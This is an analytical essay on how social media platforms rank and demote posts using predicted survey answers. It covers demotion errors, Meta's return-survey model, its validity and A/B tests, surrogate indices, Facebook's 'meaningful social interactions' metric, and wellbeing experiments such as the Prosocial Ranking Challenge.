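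Suppose a demotion removes 1,000 views. Of these, 600 are of actual clickbait, which 20% of viewers would have found worthwhile. The other 400 are of posts that the classifier flagged by mistake, which 65% of viewers would have found worthwhile. The replacement posts are worthwhile to 50% of viewers. Viewers gain 180 worthwhile views where the classifier was right (600 × 0.30) and lose 60 where it was wrong (400 × 0.15), for a net gain of 120.

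In this example, viewers' gains and losses would still balance if two-thirds of the demotions were mistakes, because a wrongly demoted post is only a little better than its replacement, while clickbait is much worse. A platform that considered only viewers could therefore tolerate many errors. The title of a paper in the index *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, suggests a similar conclusion, "Exposure to Integrity Harms is a Worse Experience Than 'Over Enforcement'".

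A count of the harm to viewers leaves out the harm to authors. If a repair guide loses 80% of its audience by mistake, its author gets nothing back when another post fills the space. The count also treats 400 lost views the same whether they are spread over 400 authors or all belong to one small newspaper. A platform has to measure the effect on authors separately, for instance by checking how many wrongly demoted posts come from the same accounts.

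Facebook considered such effects in at least one case. It had built a classifier to demote "hate bait", posts that don't clearly break its hate speech rules but attract many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the company limited the classifier to groups after its policy team found that using it on Pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that politics was the reason. He said the classifier could unfairly punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that anyone could hurt a Page by filling it with toxic comments. This is a sound technical objection, and it also applies to any survey model that uses comments as an input.

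### Current practice at Meta

Meta still demotes posts partly based on surveys. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, last updated in July 2025, describes demotions that apply to "everyone" and lists people's direct feedback as one reason for them. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* names surveys, along with likes, dislikes, comments and shares, as sources of that feedback. The strength of a demotion can vary with an account's past violations and with how confident Meta is in its decision. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the "bad for the world" model that Facebook approved in 2020.

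The company has dropped some of its demotions. In 2021 it was surveying users on whether they trusted news publishers and demoting the "broadly untrusted" ones, as Tobitt (2021) reported in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*. It removed that guideline in March 2023, according to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*. It later removed another guideline, which demoted posts that come close to breaking the rules, because it had started ranking such posts differently for each person.

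In January 2025 Meta announced a broader retreat. The BayNet's *Meta Ends Fact-Checking Restrictions* lists fewer unwarranted demotions and a requirement that automated systems be more confident before they remove a post. Meta changed its approach to political content on the same day. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, judged the algorithm changes the least clear part of the announcement and probably the most important. A company can end a blanket demotion and still rank the same posts lower for most users through personalised predictions, which outsiders would find much harder to see.

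### Majority disapproval and minority speech

If a platform demotes whatever most people dislike, it may bury posts that matter to a small group. Critics raised this problem in 2018, when Facebook said it would ask users how much they trusted news outlets. An editor at a trade publication told Digiday's *Cheatsheet* that 40% of the country hated CNN, while hardly anyone outside the business had heard of publications like his. In a poll of all users, CNN could score poorly for being divisive and the trade publication for being obscure, even if both were accurate.

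Suppose 1,000 people see a post about a religious minority's festival, and 100 of them belong to that minority. Of those 100, 90 approve of the post, as do 315 of the other 900. The remaining 595 people disapprove, so a platform that follows the majority demotes the post for everyone, including the 90 minority members who valued it most.

There is little direct evidence on how often survey models do this. Other moderation systems have made mistakes that especially affected particular groups. One of the Facebook Papers raises concerns about demotions disproportionately affecting posts about Palestine, and EFF, a US digital rights group, cited reports in January 2025 of Meta's automated systems wrongly censoring LGBTQ+ content. A model trained on the general public's answers could plausibly have the same fault, and that would be harder to correct because the model would be predicting the public's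 answers accurately.

One response is to predict each viewer's own disapproval. The festival post would then keep its score for most of the minority and be demoted for many others. TIME reported that Mark Zuckerberg approved a plan for "personalized demotions" based on users' own feedback. Meta also has a "Reduce" control that lets people change how strongly it demotes low-quality posts in their Feed, though few people use controls like these. Personalising works well for festival posts but less well for speech meant to persuade, because a minority that wants to change the majority's mind needs to reach people who disagree with it. Personalising also lets a hateful post keep its rank for people who enjoy it.

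Another reply is to demote a post only if most people in each of several groups disapprove, much as Facebook did with diverse negative reactions. This would leave the festival post alone but still demote clickbait that annoys everyone. However, the platform would have to divide its users into groups, which may require sensitive information about their religion or politics.

Neither the simple majority nor this stricter rule would protect the minority from abuse. Suppose 90% of the minority and 40% of everyone else disapprove of a post insulting the festival. Only 45% of all viewers disapprove, so a platform that follows the majority wouldn't demote the insult, although it demoted the festival post. The stricter rule wouldn't demote it either, because most people outside the minority don't object. A platform could instead demote anything that a large majority of any one group dislikes, which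 would catch the insult. But that would let every group get criticism of itself demoted, including the supporters of a politician just caught taking bribes.

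## Testing the score against later use of the platform

A model can predict people's survey answers accurately even if those answers have nothing to do with what people do later. Platforms therefore test a survey in stages. They check that its answers agree with answers to related questions, that they don't merely duplicate those answers, and that they help predict later behaviour. Then they rank a random group's feed by the predicted answers and see whether that group behaves differently. Bakhshi and colleagues took Meta's return question through all four stages. Their published version of May 2026 makes narrower claims than their October 2025 preprint.

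### Agreement with related questions, and difference from them

Convergent validity means that a measure correlates with other measures that ought to be related to it. People who plan to return for more of a certain kind of post should be more likely than others to call such posts worth their time. If they weren't, something would be wrong with one of the questions. Answers to the return question do correlate with answers about whether posts were "worth your time" (0.63) and interesting (0.58), each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.02 in the published version. In the preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.75 for the same 0.63, which can't be right because the interval should contain the estimate.

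These correlations come from fewer people than the number of answers suggests. Meta ran the three surveys separately, so the correlations could include only users who answered two of them about the same type of content. Each survey drew about 60,000 answers or more, but intervals this wide imply only a few thousand pairs of answers. Since most people ignore even one survey, those who answered two were probably unusually willing to take surveys.

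A measure has discriminant validity if it captures something different from the measures it correlates with. Bakhshi and colleagues apply a common rule that two questions may be redundant if their correlation is above 0.85. That rule is too lenient for survey answers, because careless taps lower every correlation. A fairer benchmark is the return question's correlation with itself, which Meta could find by splitting each user's answers to it into two halves. If the halves had a correlation of 0.9, then the correlation of 0.63 between returning and time well spent would show that they are different things. If the halves had a correlation of 0.65, the two questions would be measuring almost the same thing. The differences between topics, such as repair videos and celebrity clips, are better evidence of discriminant validity, and Bakhshi and colleagues found them statistically significant.

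### Predicting who comes back the next day

The third stage tests predictive validity. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether a survey answer helps predict if the user will return the next day. They counted a user as returning only if that user watched more recommended videos that day than the least active 5% of active users, so that opening the app by accident didn't count.

They first built a baseline model without survey answers. It used 28 days of each user's engagement, activity on the day of the survey, the user's reaction to the video, information about the video and its creator, and the user's age group and time on the platform. They then added the answer to one question and measured how much the forecasts improved. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. "Low-signal" users in the table are people with little engagement history.

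| Model | Answers | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal | AUC, low-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With return question | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Using answers to the return question cut wrong forecasts from 22 in 100 to 17. Neither of the other questions made a statistically significant difference. For low-signal users, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. This makes sense because survey answers add more information when the platform has little data on a user's behaviour.

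A five-point gain is large for a one-tap answer about one video. Much of it probably comes from the wording of the return question, which is about the same behaviour Meta was trying to forecast. Someone flying to a wedding tomorrow might answer "unlikely" whichever video they had just watched. That answer would be a good forecast, but Meta would learn nothing from it about the video.

The three surveys also had different samples, so comparing the questions requires a baseline for each, but Bakhshi and colleagues report only one. If the people who answered the return question were easier to forecast anyway, part of the five points didn't come from their answers. The gain from the interest answers wasn't significant, but the true effect isn't necessarily zero. Those answers raised the AUC by 0.008, about a quarter of the return question's gain.

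A bigger limitation is that the test used people's actual answers, whereas the feed uses predicted ones. Meta's model predicts answers largely from engagement data, which the baseline already includes, so a predicted answer may add far less than a real one. Meta could check this by adding predicted answers to the baseline instead of real ones and measuring the gain among users it never surveyed.

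### Ranking by the predictions

If the groups in an A/B test are large and users in one group return more often, the new ranking is almost certainly the reason. The table gives the main results for Meta's return model, its Reels interest model, and Kuaishou's EASQ, which Li and colleagues tested in two parts of the app. LT7 is Kuaishou's measure of retention over seven days.

| | Return model | Reels interest model | EASQ, part 1 | EASQ, part 2 |
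|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 14 days | Over 10 million users | 7 days | 7 days |
| Retention | Sessions per user +0.030 ± 0.026 | Gain reported without a figure | LT7 +0.042% | LT7 +0.043% |
| Engagement | Like rate +0.169 ± 0.100 | Total engagement +5.2% | Watch time +0.563% | Watch time +0.456% |
| Favourable answers to the training survey | | +5.4% | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Unfavourable answers to the training survey | | −6.84% | −0.652% | −1.129% |
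| Complaints or violations | Reported content −1.36 ± 0.11 | Integrity violations −0.34% | | |

The figures for the return model are probably relative changes, but the units are ambiguous. Bakhshi and colleagues head the column "% Δ", which suggests relative changes, but their caption calls the figures percentage point differences. Sessions per user is a count, so it can't change by percentage points. A fall of 1.36 percentage points in reported content would also require at least 1.36% of content to have been reported before the change, which seems high.

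On that reading, the effect on retention is tiny. If Dana opens the app five times a day, a 0.030% increase amounts to one extra session in about 22 months. A platform with a billion sessions a day would gain 300,000 a day, so Meta has reason to care. But the interval for the increase runs from 0.004% to 0.056%, which nearly reaches zero. The published results also include only the statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell how many other measures showed no significant change.

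The fall in reported content is much more certain, at about twelve times its margin of error. "Not interested" taps fell by 2.6 and negative feedback by 1.5. The survey may not account for all of these declines, because the return model's inputs include signs of negative feedback. A ranker that only demoted videos likely to get such feedback might have done as well, which Meta could have tested with a third group.

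Li and colleagues ran EASQ on 5.1% of traffic and describe its gains as statistically significant, but they report no margins of error. *SWIM* (2026), another Kuaishou paper, reports a seven-day test of a different ranking change on 5% of traffic, in which LT7 rose by 0.048%, with an interval of 0.01% to 0.09%. If the EASQ tests were about as precise, the interval for each gain would only just exclude zero. Two similar results are more convincing than one, but they still cover a single week. Li and colleagues take the longer viewing time as a sign of sustained value for users, but viewing time would also rise if the feed were full of content that people watch more of than they want to, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to potato chips.

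Meta writes that every use of the Reels model it deployed improved "tier 0" retention, apparently meaning its most important retention measures. The ACM RecSys abstract by Lv, Hogg and colleagues makes the same claim. Neither gives a figure, so the gain could be as small as the return model's or many times larger.

### Why a rise in the training survey is weak evidence

The Reels test changed the answers to Meta's own survey far more than the other tests changed the answers to theirs. If 300 of every 1,000 answers had been high ratings before, about 316 would be afterwards. But the new feed picks videos because the model predicts that people will rate them highly. Almost any model that predicts the answers better than chance will raise the ratings once it has enough weight in the ranking score.

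The rise confirms that the model works on videos it wasn't trained on and that its weight is large enough to change the feed, but it can't reveal a fault in the survey question. If Dana truthfully reports that videos of quarrels match her interests, the feed will show her more of them and her ratings will go up, whether or not she is glad to have watched them.

A new ranking can also change who answers. EASQ raised what Li and colleagues call "Q-rate" by 1.6% and 1.7%. If this is the share of surveys that people answer, some of the rise in satisfaction could come from extra respondents. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 answers were "satisfied" before the change. If 16 more people then answered and all of them were satisfied, the satisfied share would rise by about 0.7% even if nobody had changed their mind. That would account for most of the rise in the first part of the app and all of it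 in the second. Probably not every new respondent was satisfied, but without weighting, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from extra respondents.

The platform can avoid the first of these problems by holding back a survey question, which it asks in both groups but never uses for training. For example, Meta could train its model on answers about interest, then ask a separate random sample whether videos were worth their time. The closest published example is Facebook's p(dislike) model, which the company trained on dismissed posts and evaluated with surveys.

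The held-back question has to differ from the training question in more than wording, or scores on both will rise for the same reasons. It also has to stay out of routine launch decisions. If a team tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the held-back question, the team has started optimising for that question and needs a new one.

A large platform can collect enough survey answers to detect a small change. If 70% of answers are favourable, the team needs about 33,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, that takes at least 330 million views per group, or about 240,000 people watching 100 videos a day for two weeks. A small app would not have enough viewers to collect that many answers.

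### When prediction and causal effect come apart

Meta's two findings about interest seem to conflict. In Bakhshi and colleagues' test, knowing that a video did or didn't match someone's interests didn't significantly help predict whether they would return. But Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest brought people back more.

Differences in measurement might explain this. Bakhshi and colleagues looked at use the next day, and "tier 0" retention may cover a longer period or count something else. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not. The result depended on the survey's wording, the time scale, and whether the platform counted views or sessions.

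But both findings could be right even with identical measures, because the forecast compares people who gave different answers, whereas the A/B test compares people who got different feeds. Suppose a well-matched video leads Dana to watch for longer tonight, and she comes back tomorrow because she enjoyed the evening. The video caused her return, but her answer about it adds nothing to the forecast because the baseline model already includes how long she watched tonight. Bakhshi and colleagues removed any effect that works through the user's activity that day by including that activity in the model.

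A survey sample can also be too small to show an effect that a large A/B test would detect. Suppose each well-matched video raises the chance of returning tomorrow by 0.01 percentage points. With 58,872 answers, split evenly between good and bad matches, and 75% of people returning, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points, which is too large to detect the effect. A new ranking might give each person ten better matches a day and raise the chance by 0.1 points. An A/B test with 10 million users would detect that increase, because its margin of error is about 0.05 points.

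The opposite case, where a survey answer predicts return but improving the answer doesn't increase return, is more dangerous for a platform choosing a question. Suppose 1,000 users have free evenings, and 90% of them return the next day whatever they watch. Another 1,000 are busy, and 40% of them return whatever they watch. Users with free evenings feel better about the app, so 800 of them answer the survey favourably, compared with 200 of the busy users. Of the 1,000 people who answered favourably, 800 return. Of the 1,000 who didn't, 500 return. The answer predicts return well, with a gap of 30 percentage points, but a feed that got more favourable answers from busy users wouldn't make any more of them return.

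Free time is a confounder here because it affects both the answer and the outcome. Bakhshi and colleagues' baseline includes past activity, which is related to free time, so it removes some of the confounding. It can't remove the confounding from plans that Dana has told nobody about.

An A/B test deals with confounding, but it tests the whole ranking change. Meta's experiment shows that adding the return model probably raised sessions slightly, but not that the return question was a better choice than "worth your time", because no group got a feed that used the other question in the same way. To choose between the questions, Meta would need to train a model on each, put both models into the same formula with equally strong boosts and demotions, and compare the groups.

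### Survey answers as surrogates

Platforms mostly care about what happens over months, but their tests are usually much shorter. They would like a survey answer that they can collect this week to stand in for retention half a year from now. A short-term measure that can do this is a statistical surrogate. Platforms can also combine several measures into a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from all of them. The calculation is simple:

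estimated long-term effect = average h(S) with the new ranking − average h(S) with the old ranking

S stands for the short-term measures, and h(S) is the long-term outcome that people with those measures had in the past. Suppose the return rates in the example of free and busy users were measured six months later. Then h is 80% for a favourable answer and 50% for an unfavourable one. If a new ranking raised the share of favourable answers from 50% to 52%, the index would predict that retention would rise by 0.6 percentage points, although the true gain would be zero.

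The index works only under two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, for people with the same short-term measures, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on which ranking they got. Comparability means that the link between the measures and the outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides surrogacy into two requirements. First, no hidden cause may affect both the short-term measures and the outcome. Free time is such a cause in the example. Second, the change must affect the outcome only through the measures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates the second requirement with price discounts, which must affect later retention and revenue only through things the company can already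 observe, such as how much people read or watch and what they spend in the short term.

Item-level surveys can easily fail the second requirement. Suppose a return model fills Dana's feed with bread-making lessons. She rates each one favourably for two months, then gets sick of bread and leaves. The repetition caused the harm, and no question about a single video measures repetition. Favourable answers rose while retention fell, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

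Comparability can fail when the platform starts to act on the measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but for a new reason, so the old link no longer holds. Creators could similarly raise scores on the return question by ending every video with a promise of part two.

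Most participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. A platform would check whether the ranking changes that raised survey answers also raised retention months later. This removes much of the confounding, but chance differences between groups can still mislead. If one group happens to contain a larger share of keen users, its survey answers and retention will both be higher, even if the ranking change did nothing. The platform can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and measuring the effect on answers in one half and on retention in the other.

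Few platforms have enough long experiments for this, and those they have are a biased sample, because teams usually stop an experiment early when the results are very bad. Participants also thought that a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be badly wrong when applied to ranking. Meta's published evidence doesn't show that the return question is a surrogate for anything beyond the two weeks of its test. Bakhshi and colleagues now write that their results don't by themselves establish longer-run value for users, although the paper's title still includes "Long-Term User Value".

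### Effects that take months to appear

A platform interested only in retention may not need a survey as a surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report that the short-run effect on the outcome itself, such as the change in sessions after a week, is often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-run effect. Most participants thought that effects seldom change direction over time. Netflix's *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time, but warns that short- and long-term effects can differ substantially and lists novelty, fatigue and clickbait among the reasons.

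Survey terms fall uncomfortably close to the exceptions. Participants named changes to content quality or relevance as one of three cases where reversals are more common:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout.
- Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.
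- Facebook began sending only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first and was higher than in the control group after a year.

In all three cases, the better feed looked worse in a short test. Facebook set aside its first "bad for the world" model because sessions fell. Sessions might have recovered in the same way, but a test of a few weeks couldn't have shown whether they would.

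Even when an effect keeps the same direction, its size changes over time. Sigerson and colleagues write that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap shrank by the same percentage each day, a 7-day test would show about 15% of the final effect and a 14-day test about 28%. The small retention gains at Meta and Kuaishou could therefore grow, but they could also fade, as at Pinterest, where the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

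To test whether the survey term affects later use, a platform could withhold it from a group of accounts for six months or more while giving that group every other update. It should choose the group from all its accounts, including those of people who have stopped visiting. A short test mostly enrols people who open the app that week, so it can miss those whom a better feed might have brought back.

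## Testing the score against wellbeing and social outcomes

Even a large gain in retention wouldn't show that ranking by survey answers is good for people. A platform could test this directly by ranking a random group's feeds by predicted survey answers for several months, then asking that group and a control group how their lives were going. No platform appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that changed feeds in other ways, and most of them found no effect on wellbeing. Those results are stronger evidence if the experiments could have detected a small effect.

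### How many answers a test needs

Researchers usually measure effects on wellbeing in standard deviations. If a wellbeing score runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is an average gain of one point. Everyone might gain one point, or one person in twenty might gain 20 points while nobody else changes.

In an A/B test with two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each group is:

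n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the false positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People to ask per group if 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
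| 0.02 | 39,000 | 785,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

A 5% response rate is optimistic. LinkedIn got 0.6% in its app, and at that rate, detecting an effect of 0.01 would require inviting 26 million people per group to take the survey.

A platform can reduce the number of respondents it needs by surveying the same people before and after the change. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first one roughly halves the required sample, to about 80,000 per group. But those people have to answer both surveys. If only half of those who answer the first also answer the second, the platform needs 160,000 first answers per group, as many respondents as it would need without the adjustment.

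Experiments in which people quit social media give some idea of how large an effect to expect. In a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), which draws on documents Meta had to disclose in court. Participants knew they had quit, so some may have felt better because they expected to. In another study, quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations and quitting Instagram by 0.04, according to the newsletter Ninzaverse.

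If quitting the whole app has such a small effect, a survey term that reorders some of the posts will probably have a smaller one. This isn't certain, because quitting removes good posts along with bad ones, and a feed that removed only the bad ones could in principle help more. Still, a team planning a test would be wise to assume an effect nearer 0.01 than 0.05, and very few companies could collect enough answers to detect an effect that small.

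### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and presented the change as good for its users. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time "more valuable".

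The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal memos in which employees worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives were compatible. In a training video, one employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

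Facebook built the first version of the metric in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on leaked documents. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in return. The weights were therefore based partly on what people said they valued and partly on what led them to post more.

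| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies but otherwise the same scale.)

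A stranger's six-word insult under the parking video would earn 30 × 0.3, or 9 points. If likes between friends count in full, nine of Dana's friends would have to like the radiator guide to match that.

This formula poorly matches the survey behind it. People had told Facebook that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the points vary thirtyfold by type, and the multipliers that Metz reports would change them by little more than a factor of three. Many people also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a reshare earned at least five times as many points as a like. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A survey about feedback in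 general can't measure how differently people value a kind comment and an insult.

### What the change did for users

Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for comparison. According to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the new ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people after six months and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those without it. There was no significant change, or a barely significant one, in its measures of whether people were satisfied with News Feed, found it relevant, and saw the people important to them there.

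The 0.5% rise is tiny whether it is relative or in percentage points. If 200 of every 1,000 people had given the top rating before, 201 would do so after a relative rise and 205 after a percentage-point rise. Even the larger rise is only about 0.0125 standard deviations.

The null result on wellbeing is more informative than most because the survey sampled 100,000 people. If half of them were in the holdout, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. If only a tenth were, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Facebook's biggest ranking change in years therefore probably improved the average user's wellbeing less than quitting Facebook would have.

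Cameron and colleagues list two internal papers about how users responded to changes in MSI in mid-2018: "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" and "Evaluating MSI Metric Changes with a Comment-Level Survey". The second title suggests that Facebook also asked about individual comments, which would have addressed the gap that Burrell noticed.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. This decline and the rise in top ratings can both be true, because the holdout comparison measures the difference between two groups at the same time, while the summer surveys followed feeds over time. If the posts got worse for both groups, the comparison would not show the decline.

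The posts probably did get worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

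Dana would see those posts whether or not she was in the holdout. Facebook's experiment measured the effect of ranking one person's feed differently while everyone else's posts stayed the same, so it couldn't measure what happened when publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking.

Facebook revised the metric several times. In 2020 it filtered out deleted and single-character comments, and it cut the "angry" reaction, by then worth 1.5 points, to zero. According to the proposal for that cut, staff had consulted the communications team on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The same year, Zuckerberg was open to testing a smaller boost for posts likely to be reshared down long chains, but according to a colleague's memo he wouldn't launch it if it reduced MSI much. By then, Facebook staff were describing MSI as a growth metric. The company had introduced it as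 a proxy for wellbeing and kept using it after its own survey showed no gain in wellbeing.

### Ranking tweets by stated preference

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about individual tweets in their own feeds, whereas the Facebook survey asked about interactions in general. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who took part a total of 1,730 times. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

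Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. People felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets.

Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The overall gain is very small for a system that affects use so much. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

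Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets made up the new feed. It had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed.

Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. Suppose Dana and her brother support different parties. Ranking their feeds by their own answers would make both more pleasant by removing attacks on the reader's own party, but Dana would still see attacks on her brother's party, and he would still see attacks on hers.

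The researchers found a partial remedy, which is to break ties by leaving out the most hostile tweets. With only three possible scores and about 20 tweets, many tweets tie. If Dana wants to see 14 of them and the feed has room for ten, the platform can leave out the four most hostile without lowering its score for giving her what she wants. Breaking ties this way greatly reduced divisive content without favouring the reader's own side. The remedy would be harder to apply in a real feed, where predicted answers are decimals and seldom tie exactly, so a platform would have to decide how large a difference to treat as a tie.

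The simulation probably overstates what a platform could achieve with the same 20 tweets, because it used people's actual answers rather than predictions. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with answers, as one platform reported, choosing tweets by prediction would bring only about a fifth of the gain in stated preference. But a platform can choose from thousands of posts, which would make up some of the loss. Those posts might include civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to see. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have become happier or less hostile over several months.

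### Five new feeds on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed people's feeds for months without the platforms' help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts on Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered or removed some posts and added others before the feed appeared. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. It included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 were in a control group with unchanged feeds.

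The other participants each got one of five new rankings. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A negative number is an improvement for polarisation (here, favouring one's own party over the other) but a decline for experience and wellbeing.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
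| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should like | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
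| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

The combined effect on polarisation is statistically significant. It includes a narrowing of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-degree scale, in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

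For wellbeing, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.040 to +0.034. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.053 standard deviations, which is close to the effect of quitting Facebook, and a lower chance of detecting smaller effects. Participants also had little exposure to the changed feeds, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. The feeds on their phones were unchanged.

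Better precision would have been expensive. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and 3,739 people completed the final survey. The team would have needed about 28 times as many participants to detect an effect of 0.01 instead of 0.053.

The experience index combines four questions about the past two weeks, such as whether people had felt a meaningful connection with others or seen something bad for the world. It got worse overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones that people valued.

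Add News produced both the largest fall in polarisation and the worst experience, so a platform that ranked by its users' answers would probably not have chosen that feed. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, following people's preferences removed the other side's content from their feeds. In this experiment, people became slightly less partisan when they were shown things they hadn't asked for. The questions and platforms differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that satisfaction and lower polarisation can require different feeds.

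None of the five rankings used participants' own ratings of posts. Diverse Approval came closest to a survey prediction model, but its scores came from a language model, which estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The team didn't systematically check those estimates against real people's views, so the weak results for Diverse Approval provide little evidence about how a model trained on real answers would perform.

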